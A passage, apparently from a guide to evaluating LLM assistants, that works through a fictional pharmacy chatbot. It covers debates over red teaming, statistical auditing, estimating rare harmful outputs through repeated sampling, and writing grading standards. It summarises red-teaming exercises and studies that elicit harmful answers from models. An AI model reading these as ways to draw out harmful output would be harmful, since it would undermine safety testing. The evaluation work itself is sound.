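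This is a good argument for reading outputs early and often. But practitioners' accounts show only that they value informal checks, not that the checks catch important failures. A team that misses a failure usually doesn't know it, so its confidence is weak evidence that its checks work.

One of the interviews, for example, concerned a team that was trying out a training chatbot it had built with a range of people. A young Black woman told them it seemed "really patronizing". The team had missed this in their own reading and found out only because they had asked someone unlike themselves.

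Wrong doses are even harder to catch by feel. A reader's sense that a chatbot is patronising is evidence about its tone, but a wrong dose can sound natural to everyone except a pharmacist who checks the number. Van der Maden and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for qualities such as tone and style, and much weaker for safety requirements that depend on facts.

### Is red teaming "security theater"?

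Organised red teaming has drawn harsher criticism. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six publicly reported exercises that tested systems including GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a show of protection that reassures people without making them much safer.

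In the six exercises, the goals were often as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour. Paid online workers and conference visitors typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some kept returning to the same type of harm because it was easy to provoke, which could leave more difficult risks untested. The organisers published examples of what they had found in only three cases. Every exercise uncovered problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developers' fixes had worked.

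The evidence about time and incentives is the most persuasive because it gives a specific reason why a team could spend many hours and still miss a serious failure. The fact that no release was stopped proves less, since a developer may fix a problem and then reasonably go ahead, and companies have little reason to publish reports on products they abandon. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only what organisations chose to disclose.

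They also concede that in all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They mainly object to using the term to settle every question about safety, and they still want organisations to do red teaming alongside other tests.

OpenAI's account, by Ahmad and colleagues, is partly a reply to this criticism, which it cites. They accept that red teaming is "not a panacea", and add that it is expensive and that its findings go out of date as a product changes. They defend it by describing how the company used the results. For example, testers of one system in the DALL-E series found a gap in the safeguards against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened them before release. The company also turned testers' prompts into automated tests that were cheap to repeat.

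These examples show that red teaming has led to fixes. However, OpenAI and Microsoft were describing their own work and chose which cases to present. Neither company reports how many failures customers found that its testers had missed, so their accounts can't show how thorough the testing was.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that after a red-teaming exercise, the organisation should track each problem, decide how urgent it is, fix it, and check that the fix has not caused another. They call an exercise "performative" if none of this happens. They also think that most teams focus too narrowly on the model and start too late, and that they could question the design of the whole system much earlier.

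Others want to change who does the testing. In-house testers can share a background and rely on the developers' own list of harms. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that brought in outsiders. One was linked to NIST's pilot evaluation and open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Another, run with Singapore's IMDA, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. The paper describes the exercises' design but gives few detailed results, so it doesn't show whether hundreds of volunteers find more than a small team of experts.

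### Auditing with cases chosen along the way

Statisticians usually avoid the problems of a hand-picked test by fixing the sample in advance. That doesn't suit people who probe by hand, because they follow hunches, concentrate on areas where they have seen failures, and stop when they think they have seen enough. A standard significance test is unreliable under these conditions, because a tester who checks the result after every case and stops as soon as it looks significant will eventually raise a false alarm about a sound system.

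*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows this freedom. The test is intended for small audits, since practitioners often recommend using 10 to 50 cases.

The team begins by setting a required success rate and the smallest group of uses it cares about. A group at least that large counts as a failing group if its success rate is below the requirement. The audit then tests two opposed hypotheses:

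- **The model's hypothesis** is that no failing group exists.
- **The auditor's hypothesis** is that the auditor's way of choosing groups will lead to failing ones within a set number of cases, called the budget, and stay on them.

Strong evidence against the model's hypothesis means the auditor has found the system unreliable for some group. Strong evidence against the auditor's hypothesis means the system has passed this particular audit. If the auditor stops before either result, the audit is inconclusive.

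#### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

The method treats the auditor as a gambler who starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the system. Before each case, she chooses a group that she suspects. She draws a case at random from that group, scores the system's answer, and multiplies her money by a number that depends on the result:

- after a failure: (1 − suspected success rate) ÷ (1 − required success rate)
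- after a success: suspected success rate ÷ required success rate

The suspected rate is lower than the required one, so she wins money when the system fails and loses money when it succeeds. On average, she breaks even if the group's true success rate equals the requirement and loses money if it is higher. She can expect her money to grow only if the true rate is below the requirement.

She stops and declares a failure when her money reaches 1/α, where α (alpha) is the false-alarm risk the team will accept. If no failing group exists, the probability that her money will ever reach that level is at most α. This holds no matter how often she checks, which groups she moves between, or when she decides to stop.

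#### A worked example

Suppose the pharmacy chain requires a 95% success rate in every group that makes up at least 2% of conversations. That would be a lax standard for dosing advice, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The auditor, a pharmacist, suspects that the rate for children's medicines is only 85%. The team sets α at 0.05, so she needs to turn one unit of money into 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

Each failure multiplies her money by 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3. Each success multiplies it by 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.895. The bet is fair at the required rate, because 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 is almost exactly 1.

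As before, 500 of the 2,000 monthly conversations about children's medicines are unsafe. The pharmacist doesn't know this. She draws conversations from that group at random and judges the assistant's advice in each one, with these illustrative results:

| Cases | Results | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Two successes, then a failure | 2.4 |
| 4 to 7 | Three successes, then a failure | 5.2 |
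| 8 to 11 | Three successes, then a failure | 11.1 |
| 12 to 16 | Four successes, then a failure | 21.3 |

After four failures and 12 successes, her money is 3⁴ × (0.85 ÷ 0.95)¹² ≈ 21.3. That is more than 20, so she can stop and report that the assistant fails the requirement. With one more success before the last failure, she would have had 19.1 and needed to continue.

Her hunch about children made this possible. If she had drawn 16 conversations at random from the whole month, she would have had only about an 8% chance of seeing a failure. The overall success rate of 99.5% would also have hidden the problem, because it is well above the required 95%.

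The bet works less well when the suspected rate is far from the truth. If 7% of a group's answers fail, the group misses the 95% requirement, but with these multipliers the pharmacist's money would usually shrink. It tends to grow only when more than about 9% fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested versions in which the auditor updates the suspected rate as results come in. Another change spreads the stake over several possible starting points, so she loses less while searching for the weak group.

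#### Why passing takes longer

A run of good answers does not mean the assistant has passed. After 16 successes and no failures, the pharmacist's money would have fallen to about 0.17, which shows only that her bet against the assistant had gone badly.

To test whether the assistant has passed, she places a separate bet on success, which starts only when she reaches the end of the budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test for passing can have useful power before then, because an auditor who has found nothing might still be about to find a failing group.

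Suppose the budget is 40 cases and the pharmacist bets that the true success rate is 99%. Each success multiplies her money by about 1.04, while a failure cuts it to a fifth. She would need 73 successes in a row starting at case 40, so the assistant couldn't pass before case 112. A quick session of 20 questions can reveal a failing group but can't produce a pass under these rules.

#### How the method performed

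Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on 448 difficult science questions. They simulated the right and wrong answers so that chemistry was a weak subject in some runs and there was no weakness in others. An automated auditor used each result to predict where the next failure might be. It detected the weak subject more often than auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance. An auditor that already knew which subject was weak needed only about 15 to 25 cases. When there was no weakness, none of the methods reported one.

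The auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that did have a weak subject. Their audits were poor at finding the problem, although the math was correct and the systems really had passed.

The researchers then tested a real system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing problems and drug use, from clinical notes. They had 81 notes with human labels in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 answers to check. The system's answers matched the human labels 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The required rate was 83%, so the overall average was acceptable, but 11 categories fell short. The automated auditor started with no information about which categories were weak, but it gradually learned to draw more cases from them.

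These experiments support the mathematics and show that a good search can save a lot of labelling. They don't show how well people would do, because every auditor was a computer program. A pharmacist might have better hunches than the software, or might keep returning to a favourite topic.

#### When the guarantee applies

The auditor may choose the group by instinct but must pick the cases within it at random. If the pharmacist writes her own questions about children's medicines, she will write tricky ones. Her money may then grow because she is good at inventing hard questions, even if the assistant handles real parents' questions well enough. In most probing by hand, testers write their own questions, so the results can't support a claim about customers through this method.

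Zhou and colleagues allow auditors to use invented prompts when no real ones exist, such as before a product launches. The result then applies only to prompts produced the way the auditor produced hers. A failing group she finds may fall below the minimum size among customers, and if she finds none, there may still be one that her prompts don't represent.

For a pass to certify that the system is reliable for every large enough group, the auditor must also be one that would eventually find any failing group that existed. When that is true and the budget is large enough, the two hypotheses become exact opposites, so evidence against one is evidence for the other. An auditor can meet this condition by continuing to sample from all kinds of use while learning from the results, but not by checking only a few familiar topics. Zhou and colleagues cite the "security theater" criticism and warn against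 using a weak auditor's pass to claim that a system is reliable everywhere.

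## How many test cases it takes to see a rare failure

If a team draws its test cases at random from real use instead of inventing them, it can calculate how likely the test is to show a failure and, if none appears, how common failures could still be. The arithmetic is simple, but a few dozen cases can't reveal much about a rare failure.

### The chance of seeing at least one failure

Call the failure rate p and the number of cases n. Each case passes with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for another, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other outcome the team sees a failure, so:

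chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the pharmacy example, p is 0.005. The probability that twenty random conversations are all acceptable is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%, so only about 9.5% of such tests would show any unsafe advice. A team that read 20 fresh conversations every month would wait more than ten months on average to see a failure. By then the assistant would have given unsafe advice in more than 5,000 conversations.

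The same formula, turned round, gives the number of cases for any chance of detection c that the team wants:

n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If a system fails in 0.5% of cases, a tester needs 598 test cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That number rises to 2,995 at a failure rate of 0.1% and 29,956 at 0.01%.

### What a clean result rules out

A real team doesn't know the failure rate. If all 20 conversations pass, it can still work out which rates would have made that result surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

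upper bound after no failures = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 conversations, the bound is 13.9%. At any higher failure rate, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20. But at 13.9%, the assistant would give unsafe advice in about 13,900 conversations a month, so the clean result rules out very little.

Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is reasonably large. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use it when a monitored side effect never appears in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the exact formula for small studies, partly because it allows a stricter standard than 5%. With a 1% standard, the bound after 20 clean conversations rises to 20.6%.

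| Random conversations | Chance of seeing a failure if the rate is 0.5% | Upper bound on the rate if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 77.8% | 1.0% |
| 598 | 95.0% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.3% |

The bound applies only to the population the team sampled. In the earlier illustration, 2,000 of the 100,000 monthly conversations concerned children's medicines, so a random sample of 598 would include about 12 of them. Even if all 12 passed, the failure rate in these conversations could still be as high as 22%.

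The team can avoid this problem by sampling the risky group directly. With the illustrative figures used so far, the saving is large:

| Population sampled | Conversations a month | Failure rate | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100,000 | 0.5% | 598 |
| Conversations about doses | 10,000 | 5% | 59 |
| Conversations about children's medicines | 2,000 | 25% | 11 |

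The catch is that the team must already suspect where the failures are.

### Measuring a rate and comparing two versions

Seeing a failure takes far fewer cases than measuring how often it happens. A sample of 598 contains three unsafe conversations on average. If the team finds exactly three, the usual 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%, or 100 to 1,500 unsafe conversations a month.

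Comparing two versions is even harder. Suppose the team rewrites the assistant's instructions and this halves the true failure rate, from 0.5% to 0.25%. With 598 conversations from each version, the team should expect about three failures from the old version and one or two from the new one. In nearly a third of such comparisons, the new version would have at least as many failures as the old one by chance.

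The standard formula for the number of cases per version is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure of 7.85 assumes that the team accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance (called the power of the test) of detecting one that does. For failure rates of 0.5% and 0.25%, n is about 9,400 conversations per version, with roughly 47 failures in one sample and 23 or 24 in the other. A pharmacist who spent two minutes on each conversation would need more than 600 hours to read both samples.

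Kaur's odds calculation can also compare two specific rates. Twenty clean conversations reduce the odds that the rate is 0.5% rather than 0.25% by only about 5%. A run of 598 clean conversations divides those odds by about 4.5. If exactly one of the 598 fails, the evidence still favours the lower rate by about two to one, because the higher rate would usually have produced more than one failure.

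### When the cases resemble one another

All these figures assume random cases, independent results and perfect scoring. Cases that a tester picks by hand are not random, however many there are. Scoring errors raise the number of cases needed. If the person scoring overlooks one unsafe answer in five, a 95% chance of catching at least one takes 748 conversations instead of 598.

Random sampling keeps test cases independent even when the failures are concentrated in one topic. If every unsafe conversation concerned the same children's syrup, 598 random conversations would still have a 95% chance of including one. A team can easily lose that independence by collecting related cases together, for instance by taking 600 consecutive conversations from one Saturday afternoon, or by writing 150 questions and rewording each of them three times.

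Survey statisticians correct for clumps with a simple formula:

effective number of cases = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of cases in each clump, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a clump. At ρ = 0 the cases count as independent, and at ρ = 1 each clump counts as a single case.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation for a Google benchmark that words each of its simple questions in four ways. For the 12 best models, it was between 0.09 and 0.20. At 0.20, the pharmacy team's 600 questions in groups of four would be equivalent to about 375 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean run would rise from 0.5% to roughly 0.8%. If the team had instead written 30 questions and worded each in 20 ways, the same correlation would make the set equivalent to 125 independent questions and raise the bound to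 about 2.4%. These bounds are approximate because the formula is meant for averages.

A low correlation also means that rewording test cases is worthwhile. When one of those 12 models failed on any of the four versions in a group, it most often failed on only one.

Repeating a question word for word adds less information than asking a different one. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three answers. A small subset of pairs accounted for most of the failures, and several of those pairs failed all three times. Suppose the pharmacy team asks 20 questions 30 times each. If the assistant always fails on certain questions and never on others, the 600 answers contain no more information than 20, and the bound goes back to 13.9%.

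### Different answers to the same question

A failure can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because an input triggers it only occasionally. For example, one pharmacy assistant might give unsafe advice every time for one conversation in 200, while another might give it one time in 200 for every conversation. Both have a failure rate of 0.5%, and testers can't distinguish them by sampling conversations at random and collecting one answer for each.

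This difference matters when the team tries to fix the problem. Replaying a failed conversation with the first assistant reproduces the bad answer. The second assistant answers acceptably in 199 of 200 replays, so the team may dismiss the failure as a glitch or believe that a fix worked when it did nothing.

On a fixed budget, collecting one answer to each of many different inputs gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate than collecting repeated answers to fewer inputs. Repeated answers show how the model behaves on a particular input. Larsen advises collecting at least three per prompt, which for one model raised agreement with the majority verdict of all 20 runs to 95%. But a majority verdict is the wrong measure for rare failures, because a prompt that produces one dangerous answer in 20 still passes, and three answers have only a 14% chance of including a dangerous one.

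Sampling more answers per prompt can change how models compare. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave several models about 90 safety prompts, first sampling three answers per prompt at temperature zero, then more answers at several temperatures. Models that scored about the same in the first test could have substantially different failure rates in the second. Broadwater treats every answer as independent and acknowledges that the error bars may be too narrow if the answers aren't.

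#### One answer against ten thousand

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests from a public collection to five small open models whose developers had trained them for safety. They didn't add any of the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards. For each request they first took one answer with randomness turned off, then 10,000 at a temperature of 1.0. An LLM judge scored every answer for harm.

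| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B in the last column is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, not the share of answers that were harmful. If only one of a request's 10,000 answers was harmful, someone who sent it once would almost certainly get a safe reply. The figure matters to a company whose users send the same kinds of request millions of times, or whose product has a "try again" button.

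The judge's mistakes could inflate that column. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a request that never produced real harm would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag. The result for Olmo-3-7B is somewhat reassuring, because an error rate that high would have put far more than 17.9% of its requests in the last column. But the judge could have made more mistakes on other models' answers, and larger models may behave differently.

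Angell and colleagues also had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability rose from less than one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. So a precise estimate from 10,000 answers to one wording may not hold for another.

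#### Right once and right every time

The strongest current models are also less consistent than you would expect from their headline scores. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and collected six answers to each question. The top five models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a question's four versions four times. The average for the same five models was 85.8%.

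Small differences between models grew under this stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

The size of the drop depends on whether a model fails occasionally on many questions or repeatedly on a few. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, so if its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It got them all right 92.4% of the time because it mostly failed the same questions repeatedly. Averaged across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 63.1% to 80.5%, although with less reasoning it could already solve nearly every group of questions at least once. Because settings can affect consistency in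 this way, a team should test with the ones its customers will get.

These tests measure accuracy, and most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, which biases the selection. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often a pharmacy assistant gets a dose wrong. But systems that score 97% on single tries can differ widely in how reliable they are for a customer who keeps coming back.

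### Forecasting from near misses

If a failure happens once in 10,000 conversations, a pharmacist would need about 1,000 hours to read enough random cases for a 95% chance of seeing one. At a rate of one in 100,000, Kaur's formula gives little hope of certifying safety by counting failures. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve the odds that the rate is one in 100,000 rather than one in 200,000. Kaur checked eight evaluation suites and found them large enough to detect common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

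Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more from each case by measuring how close it came to failing. A question that has only ever produced safe answers still has some probability of producing a harmful one, and a few questions in any test set have much higher probabilities than the rest. The method uses those few to predict the riskiest question in a far larger set:

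1. Estimate the probability r that each test question produces the harmful output.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln r), which spreads out the small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share of questions that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score, and extend it to a share of one in n, where n is the number of questions expected after release.

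Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 questions to the pharmacy assistant produces a dangerous answer 0.06% of the time, which is a score of about −2.0. If the fitted line rises by 0.3 for every tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest of 100,000 should score about −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%.

The straight line is an assumption taken from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. To check it, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of questions asking for instructions to make dangerous substances, then used small samples to forecast how risky the worst question in a larger sample would be. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous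 error because it makes a system look safer than it is.

The tests were favourable in some ways. Small and large samples came from the same source, and the large ones were at most 1,000 times bigger. In most experiments the "harmful output" was a particular sentence or keyword, so the researchers could read its probability directly from the model without sampling thousands of answers.

The method did worse in a later test on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to 85,601 messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations, all marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some sample sizes. At each model's worst sample size, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast.

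This is a harsh test because Schwarzer and Niekum made each forecast from only 44 prompts, while Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000, and the published range is based on the worst size for each model. The errors also aren't always in the same direction. With 5,000 prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of five other measures.

Their explanation for the low forecasts is more worrying than the numbers, because it follows from the detection formula. If one prompt in 300 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind, a sample of 44 has about an 86% chance of containing none. The line then describes only ordinary prompts, so extending it can't reveal the dangerous kind. A pharmacy test set without any customers who take three interacting medicines would have this flaw, however carefully the team fitted the line.

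### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling takes the opposite approach. The tester draws answers from a version of the model that fails more often, then reweights them to recover the failure rate of the real one. For k answers x₁ to xₖ to the same question, the estimate is:

estimated failure probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) ÷ Q(xᵢ)

The symbol Σ means a sum over all k answers. P(xᵢ) is the probability that the real model writes the answer xᵢ, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the failure-prone version writes it. h(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable answer. A failure that the failure-prone version writes 1,000 times as often as the real model counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

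Here is an illustrative case. For a certain question, the pharmacy assistant can give two dangerous answers, A and B, and its total failure probability is 0.01%:

| Answer | Probability in the real model | Probability in the failure-prone version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00008 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |

The tester draws 200 answers from the failure-prone version and gets A 30 times and B 12 times. The estimated failure rate is (30 × 0.0005 + 12 × 0.0004) ÷ 200 = 0.000099, close to the true 0.0001. If she had drawn 200 answers from the real model, she would have had a 98% chance of seeing no failures.

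Angell and colleagues used this method on their harmful requests and on questions that tempt a model to flatter the user or make things up. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison is less certain for the rarest failures, because even 10,000 answers from brute-force sampling give only a rough estimate.

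The failure-prone version must be able to produce every bad answer that the real model can. If it almost never gives one of them, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester will have no way to tell from the result. Angell and colleagues' method also needs access to the model's internal parameters, so a pharmacy chain that rents its model from another company can't use it. They tested the method only on single questions, with models that don't reason at length before answering.

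The same reweighting works on inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies it to maths problems generated from templates, concentrating on the variants that models tend to get wrong. It estimates failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative error of about 1%, and finds that models with accuracies above 99.9% still differ by up to a factor of 2.4 in how often they fail. This is possible because the tester knows how likely each template variant is, but nobody has those probabilities for the messages that customers type.

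The search can also fail. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. For the rarest events, importance sampling over inputs often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Such an estimate doesn't show that the event is impossible, just as 20 clean conversations don't show that an assistant is safe.

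Teams without access to a model's internals can instead approach the failure in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, find the prompts that produce the most extreme tenth of responses, search similar prompts for more extreme responses, and repeat. Three stages, each keeping one in ten, correspond to a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 prompts, they estimated how often models, including the commercial GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced excessively long answers. But the prompts were strings of word fragments assembled by a program, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

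## Writing down what counts as a failure and fixing a test set

A team must decide what a failure is before it can count failures. If one pharmacist rejects an answer because the assistant never asked for the child's age, and a colleague accepts it, their counts will differ for the same assistant. To turn impressions into a repeatable test, the team writes such decisions down and applies them to a set of test cases it can rerun on every new version.

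### From logged answers to rules

The team starts with the logs of its earlier probing and any real conversations it has permission to read. Unsafe answers are rare, so learning what the faults look like from a random sample would be slow. It is better to start with conversations that are likely to go wrong, such as those about children's medicines, and leave measurement for later.

A pharmacist notes each fault in her own words, then sorts the notes into groups. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe doing this kind of work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and recommend separating two risks only if their remedies differ. By that rule, adult doses given for a seven-year-old and an eight-year-old belong in the same group, because the same repair to the search step would probably fix both. Advice that overlooks a customer's other medicines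 needs its own group.

Each group becomes a rule, and each rule needs examples. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners wrote pass-or-fail checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. All nine wanted a rule about hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" and another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same automated check, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the second person's intention. A written example of the correct output for "#Nike" would have exposed the difference.

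GovTech's standard gives a definition, an example and, for some risks, a severity level. Negative stereotypes about a protected group are level 1, and calls for violence against it are level 2.

### Quality, measurement and threshold

A team should distinguish between the quality it cares about, the way it measures that quality, and the result it will accept. For the pharmacy, the quality is whether a customer who follows the advice takes a safe amount. The measurement is the share of test conversations in which a pharmacist, with the leaflet at hand, finds that the assistant broke a rule. The threshold is the highest share at which the chain would still release the assistant.

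A measurement that suits one product can mislead when applied to another. Goh and colleagues use refusals as a practical stand-in for safety, which makes sense for a government chatbot that should stay out of medicine. Such a chatbot passes if it declines to answer one of their example prompts, about whether it is all right to take Panadol with an antihistamine. The pharmacy assistant is meant to answer that question, so counting refusals as successes would give it a better score for failing to help customers.

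The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests two ways to set thresholds. Some failures are unacceptable however good the overall score is, so the team must fix and retest every one it finds. For other failures, the team can compare the system with an earlier version, a similar product or people doing the same job. The pharmacy chain might block a release after any serious dosing failure in the test set, and require that the assistant make no more minor mistakes than the chain's pharmacists do when they answer the same questions in writing.

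IMDA's advice to set the pass mark before seeing results seems to conflict with that of Goh and colleagues, who suggest using the first results as a baseline. A team can do both by running a small pilot, choosing the pass mark, and then applying it to cases it has not yet run. But a baseline shows only how the system currently performs, so the team should base its limit on serious failures on the harm to customers. For example, if 3 of 100 pilot answers contain a serious overdose, that does not make 3 in 100 an acceptable rate.

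### A standard for the pharmacy's dosing advice

Imagine that the chain sells a fictional fever syrup. Its leaflet gives adults 10 ml and children aged six to eight 5 ml, in both cases up to four times a day with at least six hours between doses. An illustrative standard could tell graders to compare every message from the assistant with this leaflet and with what the customer has said so far, and to fail the whole conversation if any message breaks a rule:

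| Verdict | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Serious failure | Recommends a larger amount, more doses or a shorter gap than the leaflet allows for the person described, or discourages someone who has taken too much from getting help |
| Lesser failure | Gives a dose without asking about, or stating, a condition on which it depends, such as age |
| Needless refusal | Withholds a dose printed on the leaflet when the customer has supplied every fact needed |

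The chain counts needless refusals separately from unsafe advice. Otherwise, the assistant could improve its safety figure by refusing everybody.

Some answers are easy to grade. If a mother says her son is seven and the assistant recommends 10 ml, that is twice the permitted amount and a serious failure.

Suppose a father asks how much his daughter can take but doesn't mention her age. The assistant replies that children aged six to eight can have 5 ml up to four times a day, at least six hours apart. A strict grader might fail this answer because the assistant never asked how old she is, but it passes under the written rule because it states the ages the dose applies to. The team may still worry that the father of a four-year-old will notice only the "5 ml", and could tighten the rule for that reason. Either way, the team should add the answer and the verdict to the standard so that the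 next grader doesn't have to settle the question again.

An answer that is harder to grade tells the seven-year-old's mother to give 2.5 ml, "to be on the safe side". It passes because it is within every limit, but a pharmacist may well object that half a dose could leave the fever untreated. Whoever wrote the rules was thinking about overdoses, and to cover underdoses the team has to change its standard after grading has begun.

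### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues named this problem criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading leads them to change those criteria. The participants all had experience building products with language models and had up to 40 minutes to work on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now long out of date.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad answer, as the pharmacist would after reading the advice about 2.5 ml. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them, for example, began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns. That change may be harmless for a list of names from tweets, but a dosing standard that loosened from "every dose is within the limit" to "most doses are"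 would pass answers that included doses over the limit.

Drift can also make grades less honest. One participant twice marked an answer as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a study of 12 people who used LLM judges at work. The participants discovered their criteria bit by bit as they scored essays, résumés, product listings or emergency patients, and one wondered whether the list was "ever going to be exhaustive".

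It is less clear whether the later criteria are better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that graders fit their standard too closely to the few outputs they have seen. After people saw real outputs, some themes became less common in their criteria, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. For example, a pharmacist who has just read 50 conversations about children's syrup could easily forget about patients with weak kidneys.

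The team can't prevent drift, but it can choose when the standard changes. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought everyone should have to look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. If the pharmacists draft their rules using practice answers that won't count towards the result, much of the drift will happen during practice. They then give the standard a version number and don't change it during a test run. A grader who is unsure about an answer applies the current rule and records the doubt.

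Between runs, the team decides which doubts justify changing the rules. A new rule needs a reason that concerns customers, such as an untreated fever. A proposal to loosen a rule deserves more suspicion, particularly if the assistant often breaks it. The team could ask a pharmacist who hasn't seen the scores to decide.

When a team changes its definition of failure, someone has to grade the old answers again. In an illustrative case, six of 200 test answers fail in March. The team then adds a rule against doses that are too low, and in May nine of 200 fail. When the pharmacists regrade the March answers under the new rule, 14 fail, so the assistant has improved even though the recorded number of failures rose from six to nine.

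Chopra and colleagues' scoring tool, Attune, lets users record the right score for particular items. After each revision to the criteria, it shows how closely its scores match the users', which helps them see whether the change worked. This figure can mislead if users record scores mainly where they disagree with the tool, because those items don't represent the rest.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, though 40-minute sessions are too short to show that. Dosing is probably one of the easier subjects to settle criteria for, because the maximum dose on the leaflet stays the same as graders read more answers. They may still keep arguing about what counts as asking for a child's age.

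### Spreading cases over a grid

When people write test cases as they think of them, they tend to produce many versions of the same few worries. The Singapore institute recommends listing the categories and variations in advance, then choosing cases from each. The pharmacy team could use a grid of hazard, user group and difficulty. Four hazards, five user groups and three levels of difficulty would make 60 cells, and four cases in each would make 240. For the hazard of giving a child an adult dose, part of the grid might look like this:

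| User group | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
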